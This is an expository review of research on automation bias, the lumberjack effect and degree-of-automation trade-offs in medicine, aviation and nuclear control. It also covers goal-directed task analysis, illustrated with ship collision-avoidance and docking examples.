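Complacency and automation bias overlap. Complacency refers to how little an operator checks, and automation bias to the resulting errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, quote a 1996 definition that connects the two, in which automation serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". An operator who agrees with a wrong recommendation has not necessarily used the automation this way, because the case may have been hard and the operator might have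 made the same mistake alone. To show that the advice caused the error, researchers need to know what operators decide without it.

### Why advice is not simply a second opinion

A decision aid can make an operator's judgment worse, even though a second opinion could in principle improve it. Suppose a doctor correctly classifies 80 percent of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, an aid gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong about only 2 sounds in 100 and will disagree about 26. If the doctor could settle every disagreement correctly, the two together would be right 98 percent of the time.

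A doctor's opinion is often not independent of the decision aid's. A doctor who reads "septic shock" before examining the patient will probably look for a fever and a source of infection, and may not check the patient's drain until later. The recommendation has supplied a schema, the stored pattern that guides what people check, before the doctor has looked at anything. If the doctor then agrees with the aid, that agreement adds little evidence that the aid is right.

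Advice also takes time to consider. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy, which draws on some four decades of research, lists longer decision times among the effects of decision aids, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. They eliminated more boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their choices than when it also helped to generate strategies. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's.

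Bainbridge argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which of the computer's answers to accept.

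*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. This suggests that whichever opinion comes first has an advantage. If so, an obvious remedy is to have doctors commit to an opinion before they see the AI's.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

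Schlicker and colleagues tested this remedy in a randomised experiment with 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians, though they describe all 48 participants as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The others classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

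The researchers told all of them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. In fact, they had set its answers by hand so that it was correct for 90 percent of the first ten sounds, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and none in the last block. In that block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, where guessing would have given 50 percent. The AI's advice was always wrong in the last block, so participants overrode it more often than not. The recordings do not seem to have become harder, because participants who classified them before seeing the advice showed no significant decline in the accuracy of their initial answers. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, which would have scored 90 percent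 alone. From the second block onwards, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people had done before seeing its advice.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the AI was always wrong by the end.

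Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who classified first scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that classified first, confidence in their initial answers fell over the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers did not.

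The doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the AI, given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time, believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the odds are six to one in favour of the AI, because the probability that only the AI is right is 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192, and the probability that only the doctor is right is 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032. Committing to an opinion first does not change these odds. The doctor needs evidence that the 96 percent figure no longer holds, but the trials as described had no step that revealed the correct answer.

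The study is therefore better evidence that people fail to notice a deteriorating aid than that they are careless. It is limited because participants had no access to the patient or to other clinical information, the AI always got worse in the same order, and few real systems would decline to zero accuracy within 40 cases. A real malfunction might be harder to notice, but other hospital staff or monitoring software might detect it.

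### What accidents add

Experiments of this kind last about an hour and harm nobody, but accidents show whether experienced operators have the same problems at work. In 2024, Endsley reviewed Gawron's list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013, which includes Eastern Flight 401. She found problems with awareness or being out of the loop in 15 of them (58 percent), confusion about what the automation was doing in 27 percent, and difficulty directing it in 36 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases had several problems.

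Two cases on the list show how these problems combine. In June 1990, the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching San Diego meant to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees but set a descent rate of 3,000 feet a minute. The crew caught the mistake only after the aircraft had gone below its minimum altitude. In January 1992, the crew of another A320, approaching Strasbourg, apparently selected 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees. They did not catch the mistake, and the aircraft crashed. Both crews had trouble directing the automation, but the second also failed to notice what it was doing.

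Gawron chose the cases as examples of trouble with automation, so the percentages describe only those cases, not how often automation causes a loss of awareness. Estimating that rate would also require knowing how many flights used the same equipment safely and how often crews lost track of the situation without it. Most of the cases also involve autopilots and other systems that act, so they are weaker evidence about aids that only give advice.

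Over the same decades, flying became much safer. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that airline disasters had become increasingly rare as manufacturers added automation, while automation-related crashes made up a growing share of those that remained. That share can grow even if the number of automation-related crashes stays the same. For example, if automation plays a part in 4 of 40 crashes in one decade and 4 of 10 in a later one, its share rises from 10 to 40 percent.

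## Does more automation mean less awareness?

Taken together, experiments suggest that awareness tends to fall as automation rises. Experimenters give people different amounts of help with the same task and then make the help fail. This lets them test whether people keep better track of events with less automation, which accident records cannot show. The tendency is weak, however, and most of the participants were students. In the most disputed experiment, which tested professional nuclear operators, measured awareness rose with automation.

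### Ranking systems by degree of automation

To compare such experiments, researchers rank systems by their degree of automation (DOA). A system ranks higher if it does more within a stage, takes over a later stage, or both. For example, software that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses. The ranking doesn't measure how much more automated one system is than another.

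Some systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are. Suppose one hospital program makes the diagnosis by itself but leaves the treatment entirely to the doctor, while another offers a few possible diagnoses and then a few possible treatments. The first does more of the analysis, and the second does more to select the action. Researchers can't rank the two programs because they have no common scale for both kinds of work.

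Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote an American aviation working group that described a similar problem at airlines. The group reported that several airlines wrote policies arranging cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels, but dropped the hierarchy after some experience with it because pilots select the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle separately and combine them in different ways.

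### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues expected a higher degree of automation to bring a trade-off, which they called the "lumberjack effect" after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. While the automation works, the operator and the machine should perform better together, and the operator should have less to do. When it fails, the operator should perform worse than with a less automated system, partly because of lost awareness.

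In intensive care, doctors whose software recommends treatments would probably treat patients faster, most of the time, than doctors whose software only makes a diagnosis. But they would probably do worse when the software recommends the wrong drug, because they have not been choosing treatments themselves and have a weaker grasp of the patient's condition.

A designer would want to know the shape of this trade-off as well as its direction. If the operator's awareness held steady until the machine was doing almost everything, the designer could automate up to that point without reducing it.

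### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported how large the effects were, so they ranked the conditions in each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by outcome. They treated two conditions as tied if their outcomes did not differ significantly.

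Onnasch and colleagues then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair comes in the opposite order, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. In an experiment with three conditions (manual work, an alert, and a full recommendation), awareness might be significantly lower with the recommendation than in the other two conditions, which do not differ from each other. Two of the three pairs then come in opposite orders in the two rankings, and the third is tied. Tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −.82, where 3 is the number of pairs and 2 the number without a tie. It would be −.82 however large the drop in awareness, so long as the difference was significant.

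| Outcome | Experiments with data | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, and the benefit for routine performance is the clearest result. Return-to-manual performance, which is how well operators do the task themselves after the automation breaks down, got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it.

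The result for awareness is much less secure. Of the 11 experiments with data, five showed a loss as automation increased, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. The reported probability of getting an average this negative by chance was .049, just under the usual threshold of .05. But this came from a one-tailed test, which can detect only a loss. A test that allowed for a change in either direction would have given about .10. Onnasch and colleagues themselves urged caution about this result because they had so few studies.

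They also counted some errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. This brings back the circularity that critics of situation awareness complain about. One of the four "no effect" results comes from an experiment with air traffic controllers in which, according to Endsley, nobody measured awareness.

### Is there a jump when the machine starts choosing?

Onnasch and colleagues were most interested to find that the harm seemed to jump when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. For the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, they reported a correlation of −.90 between degree of automation and return-to-manual performance, against −.34 overall. They explained the jump by the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better when they have produced them. An operator who chooses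 each action would learn more about the situation than one who approves a machine's choice.

The meta-analysis's table of results gives this claim very little support. Only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance, −.816 and −1, and the reported figure is their average. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, also co-wrote the meta-analysis. That is no reason to distrust either experiment, but two results from one group are too few to establish a boundary that designers everywhere should respect, especially since tau does not measure the size of the harm.

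The table shows no jump for awareness. Three of the six experiments have awareness data, with values of 0, 0 and −.707. Their average, −.24, is slightly closer to zero than the average for all 11. The experiment with a tau of −1 for return-to-manual performance is one of the two that showed no change in awareness. Operators may well recover worse from a failure when a machine has been choosing for them, but these data do not show that lower awareness is the reason.

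### Do professionals show the same effect?

All but four of the 18 experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who had studied operators in realistic simulators for some 20 years, looked at those four separately. Two tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a task that might exist in the future. A third tested air traffic controllers, and the fourth tested airline pilots. Three of the four had results for awareness, all zero. Only the experiment with controllers had a result for return-to-manual performance, which was also zero.

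Endsley replied in 2024 that these zeros mean little. One military experiment had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. The 20 controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, though the difference was not significant (p = .14). She is right that the ranking method treats an experiment too small to detect an effect as if it had found no effect. But a p-value of .14 is also weak evidence that the effect exists, so the four experiments don't settle the question for professionals.

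Jamieson and Skraaning reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, with a computer system that helped them carry out procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation.

In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing pressure-relief valves. One valve stuck open, and the computer system could not go on to the next step. After a plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown, the faulty valve became a problem again, and the crew had to close a separate block valve to limit the loss of coolant. More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' performance or workload. Their measured awareness increased with automation, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect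 predicts.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that Jamieson and Skraaning had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation itself. In that study, a valve had failed. To test the effect, the procedure system would have to become unavailable or suggest a wrong step. An aid that still works may help people deal with a fault elsewhere, and a more automated aid may help them more.

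Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. The objection, which seems right, is that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings may show that crews with more automation had a better idea of what mattered, which is part of understanding a situation, but they do not show what the crews knew about the plant when the valve stuck.

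The crews' own opinions did fit the lumberjack effect. As the degree of automation increased, they reported more trouble working with it and felt more out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these opinions little weight because performance had not changed, and later suggested that the crews might simply have disliked unfamiliar equipment. That is possible, but people using automation may be more inclined to overrate their awareness than to underrate it. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automated systems overestimated their awareness and were slower to recognise hazards than people driving by hand. If nuclear operators are similar, crews' reports of feeling out of the loop deserve to be taken seriously.

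Another criticism was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this well in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), where they stood by their conclusions and reanalysed the data with two further scenarios added. They calculated that this gave the test a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. Response time and task performance still showed no sign of depending on the degree of automation (p = .78 and .70). But more data of the same kind could not answer the objections to the type of failure or the measure of awareness. The experiment also had not measured routine performance, so it could not have shown both sides of the trade-off.

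### What counts as an automation failure?

Skraaning and Jamieson took up the objection about the valve in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly, as a breakdown of the support system alone, or so broadly that any surprise counts. They proposed several categories, including "systemic" failures, in which the automation works as designed but something it depends on does not.

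One example is Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter gave a false height, and the automatic throttle cut the engine power as though the aircraft were about to touch down. The throttle was working properly, so this was not an automation failure if the term covers only breakdowns of the automation itself. A definition that narrow would be little help in preventing similar crashes.

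Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that a better classification will settle much. Someone still has to decide whether the "system" that failed includes the people and organisation around the machine, and that decision affects who gets the blame. A crash like the Amsterdam one could count as an automation failure or as the manufacturer's failure to test for a bad altimeter reading.

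Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that a stuck valve that halts a procedure is typical of many real failures. She accepted the other criticisms by Wickens and colleagues, and added that the crews probably expected another stuck valve after the first and that people are least likely to fall out of the loop when they follow a checklist without competing tasks. She also argued that the lumberjack effect describes a probability, so a few contrary results do not refute it.

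In a rejoinder to 15 commentaries on their paper, including Endsley's, Skraaning and Jamieson said she had misunderstood the crews' work. The operators had to watch the rest of the plant and deal with several problems at once. They added that many crews did not learn the solution, since some never found the block valve and others found it late. Skraaning and Jamieson thought that randomising the order of conditions for each crew sufficiently answered the point about expectation. Random order partly answers it by keeping expectation from consistently favouring one condition, but with eight crews, expectation can still add enough variation to hide a real difference.

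Their argument about probability was stronger. If the effect depends on competing tasks, training, the display and the type of failure, as Endsley says, a designer cannot predict it from the degree of automation alone. A control room designer needs to know whether the effect will occur in that room, and an average over experiments with students does not show that.

The nuclear experiment is therefore evidence against a universal lumberjack effect when automation stops because of a fault elsewhere, which is a common kind of failure. It gives no evidence about an aid that keeps running but gives wrong recommendations. However, other experiments in the nuclear industry, using paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures, found that operators' awareness fell as automation increased, even though performance improved and mental workload fell.

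### Tests since 2025

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. Half had software that highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude, including pairs that would pass safely, and they had to decide which pairs to separate. The other half had software that found the true conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

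When the aid missed a conflict, the students with highlighting resolved it faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. During the task, Griffiths and colleagues asked the students about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement, but not about the traffic, so their results do not show that awareness was the reason. Students in both groups resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. Less automation usually leaves people with more work, so this is a reason to be cautious about reducing it.

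Researchers at the same university then ran an experiment with 192 participants in which the automation failed only once. This time, the proportion of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with highlighting alone than with automatic resolution alone. Participants with highlighting seem to have relied on it to direct their attention, so they did not look at the pair it left out.

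The difference between the two experiments may be due to practice. Seeing the highlighting miss several conflicts gives people a reason to check the other aircraft, which they don't have at the first failure. If so, experiments with repeated failures may make simple aids look safer than they would be in a very reliable system. A third group in the single-failure experiment had both highlighting and automatic resolution. When only the automatic resolution failed, they detected the problem about 24 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone, because the highlighting still marked the conflict.

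In a 2026 experiment on the stages of automation, more automation of decisions and actions improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness. This result fits the prediction of Onnasch and colleagues better than the results of their six studies do.

Who decides when to hand over control may also matter. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study* describes an experiment in which either the person or the system controlled the handover. When workload fell, people did better if they had controlled the handover themselves. The researchers suggest that operators may not regain awareness immediately after a system takes over automatically and then returns control. Degree of automation does not capture this difference, because the machine may do the same amount of work whoever controls the handover.

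All of these experiments used a limited task, and the participants had at least some training in it. But nearly a billion people use generative AI, mostly without training, for tasks of almost any kind, as Pak (2026) points out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. Pak leaves open whether the lumberjack effect persists, grows or changes form under those conditions.

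### Why awareness sometimes rises

When automation improves awareness, the usual explanation is that it frees attention, at least until other tasks compete for it. Endsley adds that awareness varies more under automation, rising when people make an effort and falling when they are busy or distracted.

The meta-analysis only partly supports this. Three of the experiments with data on awareness had no competing task, so participants could use any spare attention to follow the situation. Awareness rose with automation in one of them (tau = +.60) but fell in the other two (−.84 and −.63). One of those two was Endsley and Kiris's 1995 study, whose participants seem to have understood less because they no longer worked out the decisions. People may not use the attention that automation frees to learn more about the situation.

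The aid may also provide information that operators would otherwise have to find. A computerised procedure takes a crew through the relevant equipment step by step, which could be why the nuclear crews with more automation had a better idea of which parameters mattered. Any such gain would depend on what the system displays, which can differ greatly between systems with the same degree of automation.

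### Are medium levels best?

After their 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris suggested that designers prefer medium levels of automation, which keep the operator involved in decisions while providing some help. Onnasch and colleagues disputed this in 2014, arguing that each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, so no middle level offered the benefits without the drawbacks. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over.

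The meta-analysis could not have found that awareness is best at a medium level of automation, because it used Kendall's tau, which detects only a consistent rise or fall. If awareness is low with manual work, high with medium automation and low again with full automation, tau is near zero and the experiment counts as showing no effect. The meta-analysis therefore neither confirms nor refutes the advice to prefer medium levels.

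One flight simulator experiment gives the advice some support. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, 24 cadet pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator fully automated, with automatic thrust off, and by hand. They reacted faster with automatic thrust off than in fully automated flight, and their workload did not increase significantly. Recordings of their brain activity also suggested that they were less drowsy. Situation awareness requires being awake, but a pilot who is awake may still not know what the autopilot is doing.

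Jamieson and Skraaning would abandon levels of automation as a guide to design. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. The degree of automation still matters, but choosing a level leaves most of the design undecided.

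The designer also has to weigh how often failures occur and how much harm they cause. Suppose a hospital is choosing between software that only diagnoses and software that also recommends a treatment. In 10,000 cases, the recommendations prevent 20 routine errors, but the software fails 50 times. Doctors who have been choosing treatments themselves recover from 45 of these failures, while doctors who have been following recommendations recover from only 35, so the recommendations also add 10 errors. They are worth having if all the errors are equally serious, but not if an error after a failure does three times as much harm as a routine one.

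Published averages cannot supply these numbers for a particular hospital, so the designer would have to estimate them by testing both versions with the doctors who will use them. The designer would have to include cases where the software is confidently wrong and cases where it stops, and pay most attention to how each doctor handles the first failure.

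## How do analysts establish what an operator needs to know?

Analysts have to work out what information the operator will need, whatever the degree of automation. The most widely used method is goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), which Endsley first proposed in 1993. It produces a list of SA requirements, which are the facts, interpretations and projections that the operator needs for each decision.

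Designers build the interface from this list, and researchers often reuse it to write the questions that test operators' awareness. *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis* (Nasser-Dine, 2021) points out that a mistake in the list therefore affects both the design and its evaluation. If the analyst leaves an item out, the display may not show it and the test may not cover it.

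### How the analysis works

The analyst first chooses a role, such as the officer in charge of a ship's bridge, because people who work side by side can need different information. Before interviewing anyone, the analyst reads whatever documents describe the work and, where possible, watches people do it.

In the interviews, the analyst asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve and what achieving it involves. The answers form a hierarchy, with an overall goal at the top and sub-goals beneath it. Under each sub-goal, the analyst writes, as questions, the decisions the operator has to make. A ship's officer can say what information is needed to answer "Do I have to give way to this ship?", whereas a heading such as "collision risk" would be too vague.

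For each question, the analyst asks what the operator would need to know to answer it, and why. An officer might want to know the other ship's course, which is a level 1 requirement. If the officer explains that the course helps show which ship has to give way, the analyst has found a level 2 requirement. To find level 3 requirements, the analyst asks what could change over the next 20 minutes.

Other experts then check the draft for errors and omissions. The analyst revises it and shows it to more experts, ideally until they have nothing important to add or correct.

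### Should the officer accept the turn?

Suppose an officer is alone on the bridge of a cargo ship heading north at 12 knots. A tanker 5.7 nautical miles away, off the starboard (right-hand) bow, is heading west at the same speed. If neither ship changes course, the tanker will cross ahead in about 20 minutes, passing within 0.14 miles (about 260 metres) of the cargo ship. The officer wants to stay at least half a mile from other vessels. A collision-avoidance aid recommends a 20-degree turn to starboard, which would increase the closest approach to 1.1 miles if the officer made it at once.

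These figures depend on the ships' tracks, which are estimates of where each vessel is and how it is moving. The tracks come mainly from radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Radar detects vessels by reflection, and the ship's equipment works out their course and speed from successive positions. AIS receives the name, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast. Both sources can be wrong or out of date, so the officer also has to judge how far to trust each track.

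The analyst's goal here is "pass other vessels safely", and the decision is "Should I accept the recommended turn?" The requirements might look like this:

| Level | What the officer needs to know | Only because of the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position, course and speed of the officer's own ship and each vessel nearby | No |
| 1 | Source and age of each track | No |
| 1 | The recommended turn, and whether it has changed | Yes |
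| 2 | Whether the closest approach on the present course is below the limit | No |
| 2 | Whether the turn complies with the collision rules | No |
| 2 | Whether the aid has all the relevant traffic | Yes |
| 3 | Closest approach to each vessel after the turn | No |
| 3 | Time left for a safe manoeuvre | No |
| 3 | New conflicts that the turn would create | No |
| 3 | How the advice will change if another vessel alters course | Yes |

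Some of these take more judgement than others. The tanker is on the cargo ship's starboard side, so the cargo ship has to give way under the international collision rules. But *Safe Vessel Operations* points out that the rules use words such as "early", "substantial" and "safe" without giving numbers, so the officer has to decide whether 20 degrees is substantial enough for the tanker's crew to notice.

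The time left is easier to calculate. If the officer waits longer than about 12 minutes, the same 20-degree turn will no longer keep the ships half a mile apart. The actual time limit is shorter because a loaded ship takes time to respond to its rudder.

An officer choosing a turn without an aid would need seven of the ten items. The other three come from how these aids work. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator test of a commercial aid with 19 Swedish navigators. The aid calculated its suggestions as if other ships would keep their course and speed, and updated them as the traffic changed. For technical reasons, it received AIS data but no radar data. This did little harm in the simulator, but many small fishing boats at sea carry no AIS. An aid without radar data could recommend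 a turn towards a boat that the officer can see on the radar.

### Why analysts ask about goals

If analysts only asked operators which instruments they look at, or copied the steps from a manual, they would get a good description of the present equipment, including its faults. Operators can't look at information they aren't given, and they may spend much of their time on readings they need only because the equipment doesn't combine them. In GDTA, a goal is something the operator has to achieve with any equipment, such as passing the tanker safely. A task is what the operator does with the equipment at hand, such as reading the tanker's course off the radar.

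*Using Goal Directed Task Analysis to Identify Situation Awareness Requirements* examines the ambulance work of emergency care practitioners in England, who are advanced paramedics able to treat patients at home or refer them to other services. Abd Hamid and Waterson spent 40 hours riding along with two practitioners, then interviewed 15 practitioners and three dispatch staff. Each practitioner they interviewed checked the goals and requirements identified in the earlier interviews.

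The terminal in the practitioners' vehicles gave them a code for the patient's general condition, along with age, sex and address. An analysis that started from the terminal would have listed only those four items. Abd Hamid and Waterson started from the goal of evaluating the patient's clinical and social needs, so they also listed medical history, test results and what a practitioner can observe in the patient. They describe patients and their surroundings as displays, because practitioners get vital information from skin colour, breathing sounds and temperature. They also suggest that an electronic patient record could send information to practitioners before they arrive. Studying how practitioners use the existing terminal would not reveal this improvement.

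The study also shows that an analyst must choose carefully whose goals to use. The national target measured how quickly practitioners reached the patient, but their role was to provide the right care in the right place. An analyst who adopted the target as the main goal would identify many requirements about routes and traffic and few about what to do on arrival.

The ship example depends more on technology, because nobody can accept a recommended turn without an aid that recommends one. One solution is to analyse the work twice. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, describes an analysis of collision avoidance that covered conventional navigation as a baseline and then the supervision of an automated system. For the cargo ship, the analyst would first ask how the officer should avoid the tanker, and then what the officer needs to judge the aid's recommendation.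 This keeps the officer's own requirements on the list even if the aid normally handles them.

### Eight pilots and a difficult wharf

Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, applied the method to a single manoeuvre. They studied marine pilots, specialists in local waters who board ships and direct them into port. For an earlier GDTA, Sharma, Nazir and Ernstsen (2019) had interviewed seven experienced ship's navigators and found that they depended heavily on the pilot for some of their information. Haffaci and colleagues wanted to know what information the pilots themselves needed.

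The analysts chose wharf 16 at Trois-Rivières, on the Saint Lawrence River in Canada. The wharf lies at right angles to the river, so the pilot has to turn the ship 90 degrees to enter the dock while the current pushes the ship sideways. Large ships can take up to 30 minutes to stop, so the pilot has to plan well ahead.

An expert with over 20 years' experience helped the researchers prepare an interview guide and a preliminary breakdown of the task. The researchers then interviewed eight pilots, who had an average of 13.9 years' experience, for one to two hours each by video call. To help the pilots remember the manoeuvre, they played a recording of a docking and showed charts of the wharf. They also showed the pilots the analysis so far and revised it based on their comments.

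The analysis produced eight main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 requirements, of which 80 were at level 1, 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The pilots had two ways of docking when they came downstream, but their goals and requirements were similar, which suggests that the findings don't just reflect one pilot's habits.

Projection can be just as important as the other levels, even though level 3 has fewer requirements. To make the turn into the basin, for example, the pilot needs seven items at level 1, including the wind, the current and the engine power. The pilot uses these to make five judgements at level 2, such as how far the wind and current will affect the ship's drift. The pilot needs these twelve items largely to get three projections right at level 3: the speed and position to expect at the turn, and how far and how fast the ship will swing.

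The published extract also shows how hard it is to keep equipment out of the analysis. For the decision about where to start the turn, it lists the pilots' level 1 requirements as looking outside, the electronic chart, and reports from the officer at the bow. These are sources of information, so a designer who wanted to replace the chart would still have to find out what the pilots look for on it. The main goals also follow the order of the manoeuvre, from planning to the final position at the dock. One of them, a 180-degree turn to face the current, seems to apply to only one of the two ways of docking.

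### Steps and constraints

Analysts often use hierarchical task analysis to study how people do a job. They divide the whole task into smaller ones until they reach simple operations, and record the order in which people carry them out. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses Chinese accident reports to identify nine collision-avoidance tasks on conventional ships, then sorts them by whether the crew was gathering information, deciding or acting.

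For the officer and the tanker, the steps might be to detect the tanker, assess the risk of collision, work out which ship gives way, check the recommended turn, order it, and watch until the tanker is clear. This analysis works well for finding missing steps, such as when an officer orders the turn and goes back to the paperwork without checking that the distance is increasing. It would also show where the work could be shared, for instance by having a lookout watch the tanker.

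But a designer cannot tell from the step "check the recommended turn" what the officer should check it against. An officer could compare the turn with the tanker's track, find that the turn works, and never learn that the aid has left out a fishing boat. An analyst can add information needs to each step, but the steps may change when the equipment does. Haffaci and colleagues combined the methods by using a hierarchical task analysis to prepare for their interviews about goals.

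Work domain analysis starts from the system that the operator controls. The analyst describes the system's purposes, the functions that serve them and the physical parts that carry out those functions, then links them to show why each part is there and how each purpose is achieved. *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation* (Procee, Borst and colleagues, 2017) applies this analysis to collision avoidance. A ship has to make progress, keep a safe horizontal distance from other ships and objects, and keep enough vertical clearance above the seabed and below bridges and power cables. Progress depends on direction and speed. To change direction, the ship has to turn at a certain rate, which requires sideways force from its rudder.

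In the ship example, these links reveal a gap in the table of requirements. Turning away from the tanker also takes the ship over a different part of the seabed. If there is a shoal to the east, the officer has to reject the turn however well it clears the tanker. The table omits depth because it covers only the goal of passing other vessels. A complete GDTA would probably cover depth under a separate goal of not running aground, but the analyst might still fail to connect the two goals. Work domain analysis makes the connection hard to miss, since both goals depend on the ship's direction.

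Procee and colleagues argue that goals alone cannot describe a watch officer's work, because the sea is an open system in which things happen that no designer foresaw. Their example is an uncharted buoy, which could be a harmless wave-measuring instrument or could mark a wreck the officer has not yet heard about. No list of decisions will include every such case, but an officer who can see the ship's limits and the space around it has a better chance of working out what to do.

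This is a good reason to add a work domain analysis, though it cannot replace GDTA. The constraints it identifies do not show which information the officer needs first when a recommendation appears, and an analysis of the ship and the sea would not cover stale tracks or missing traffic unless the analyst included the aid in the system. Procee and colleagues supplement their work domain analysis with an analysis of the steps from noticing an object to acting on it, including the shortcuts that experienced officers take.

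### What experts leave out

GDTA depends on people being able to explain what they know. The pilots at Trois-Rivières described the docking from memory because the pandemic prevented the researchers from going aboard. Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts may have missed knowledge the pilots use without putting it into words. All of the pilots were also highly experienced, and less experienced pilots may attend to different things.

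Experts may also describe how the work is supposed to be done. *What is your Intention*, a study of 1,431 recorded radio conversations between ships, found that officers avoid collisions more collaboratively than the rules alone would suggest. An analyst who relied on the rules, or on officers who recited them, could easily miss that an officer needs to know what the other crew intends to do.

The table for the cargo ship has this gap too. The officer may need to know whether the tanker is about to turn, and a short radio call could settle it. Some evidence suggests that knowing the other vessel's intentions matters. Haffaci and colleagues describe an experiment by Chauvin and colleagues, who tested trainee officers on 11 requirements during a simulated crossing encounter. Interpreting the rules and anticipating the other vessel's intentions seemed to influence the trainees' decisions more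 than perceiving the elements of the situation. The trainees had less than two years at sea, so experienced officers might differ.

Analysts do best to check interviews against what people do. For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe combined interviews with observation on the bridge and a study of the collision rules, drawing on 11 navigators. Observation also has limits. Abd Hamid and Waterson could not predict when emergencies would occur, and in 40 hours they saw a narrower range of cases than they had hoped. Recordings can cover far more encounters, but radio recordings include only those in which somebody made a call.

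### Too many requirements

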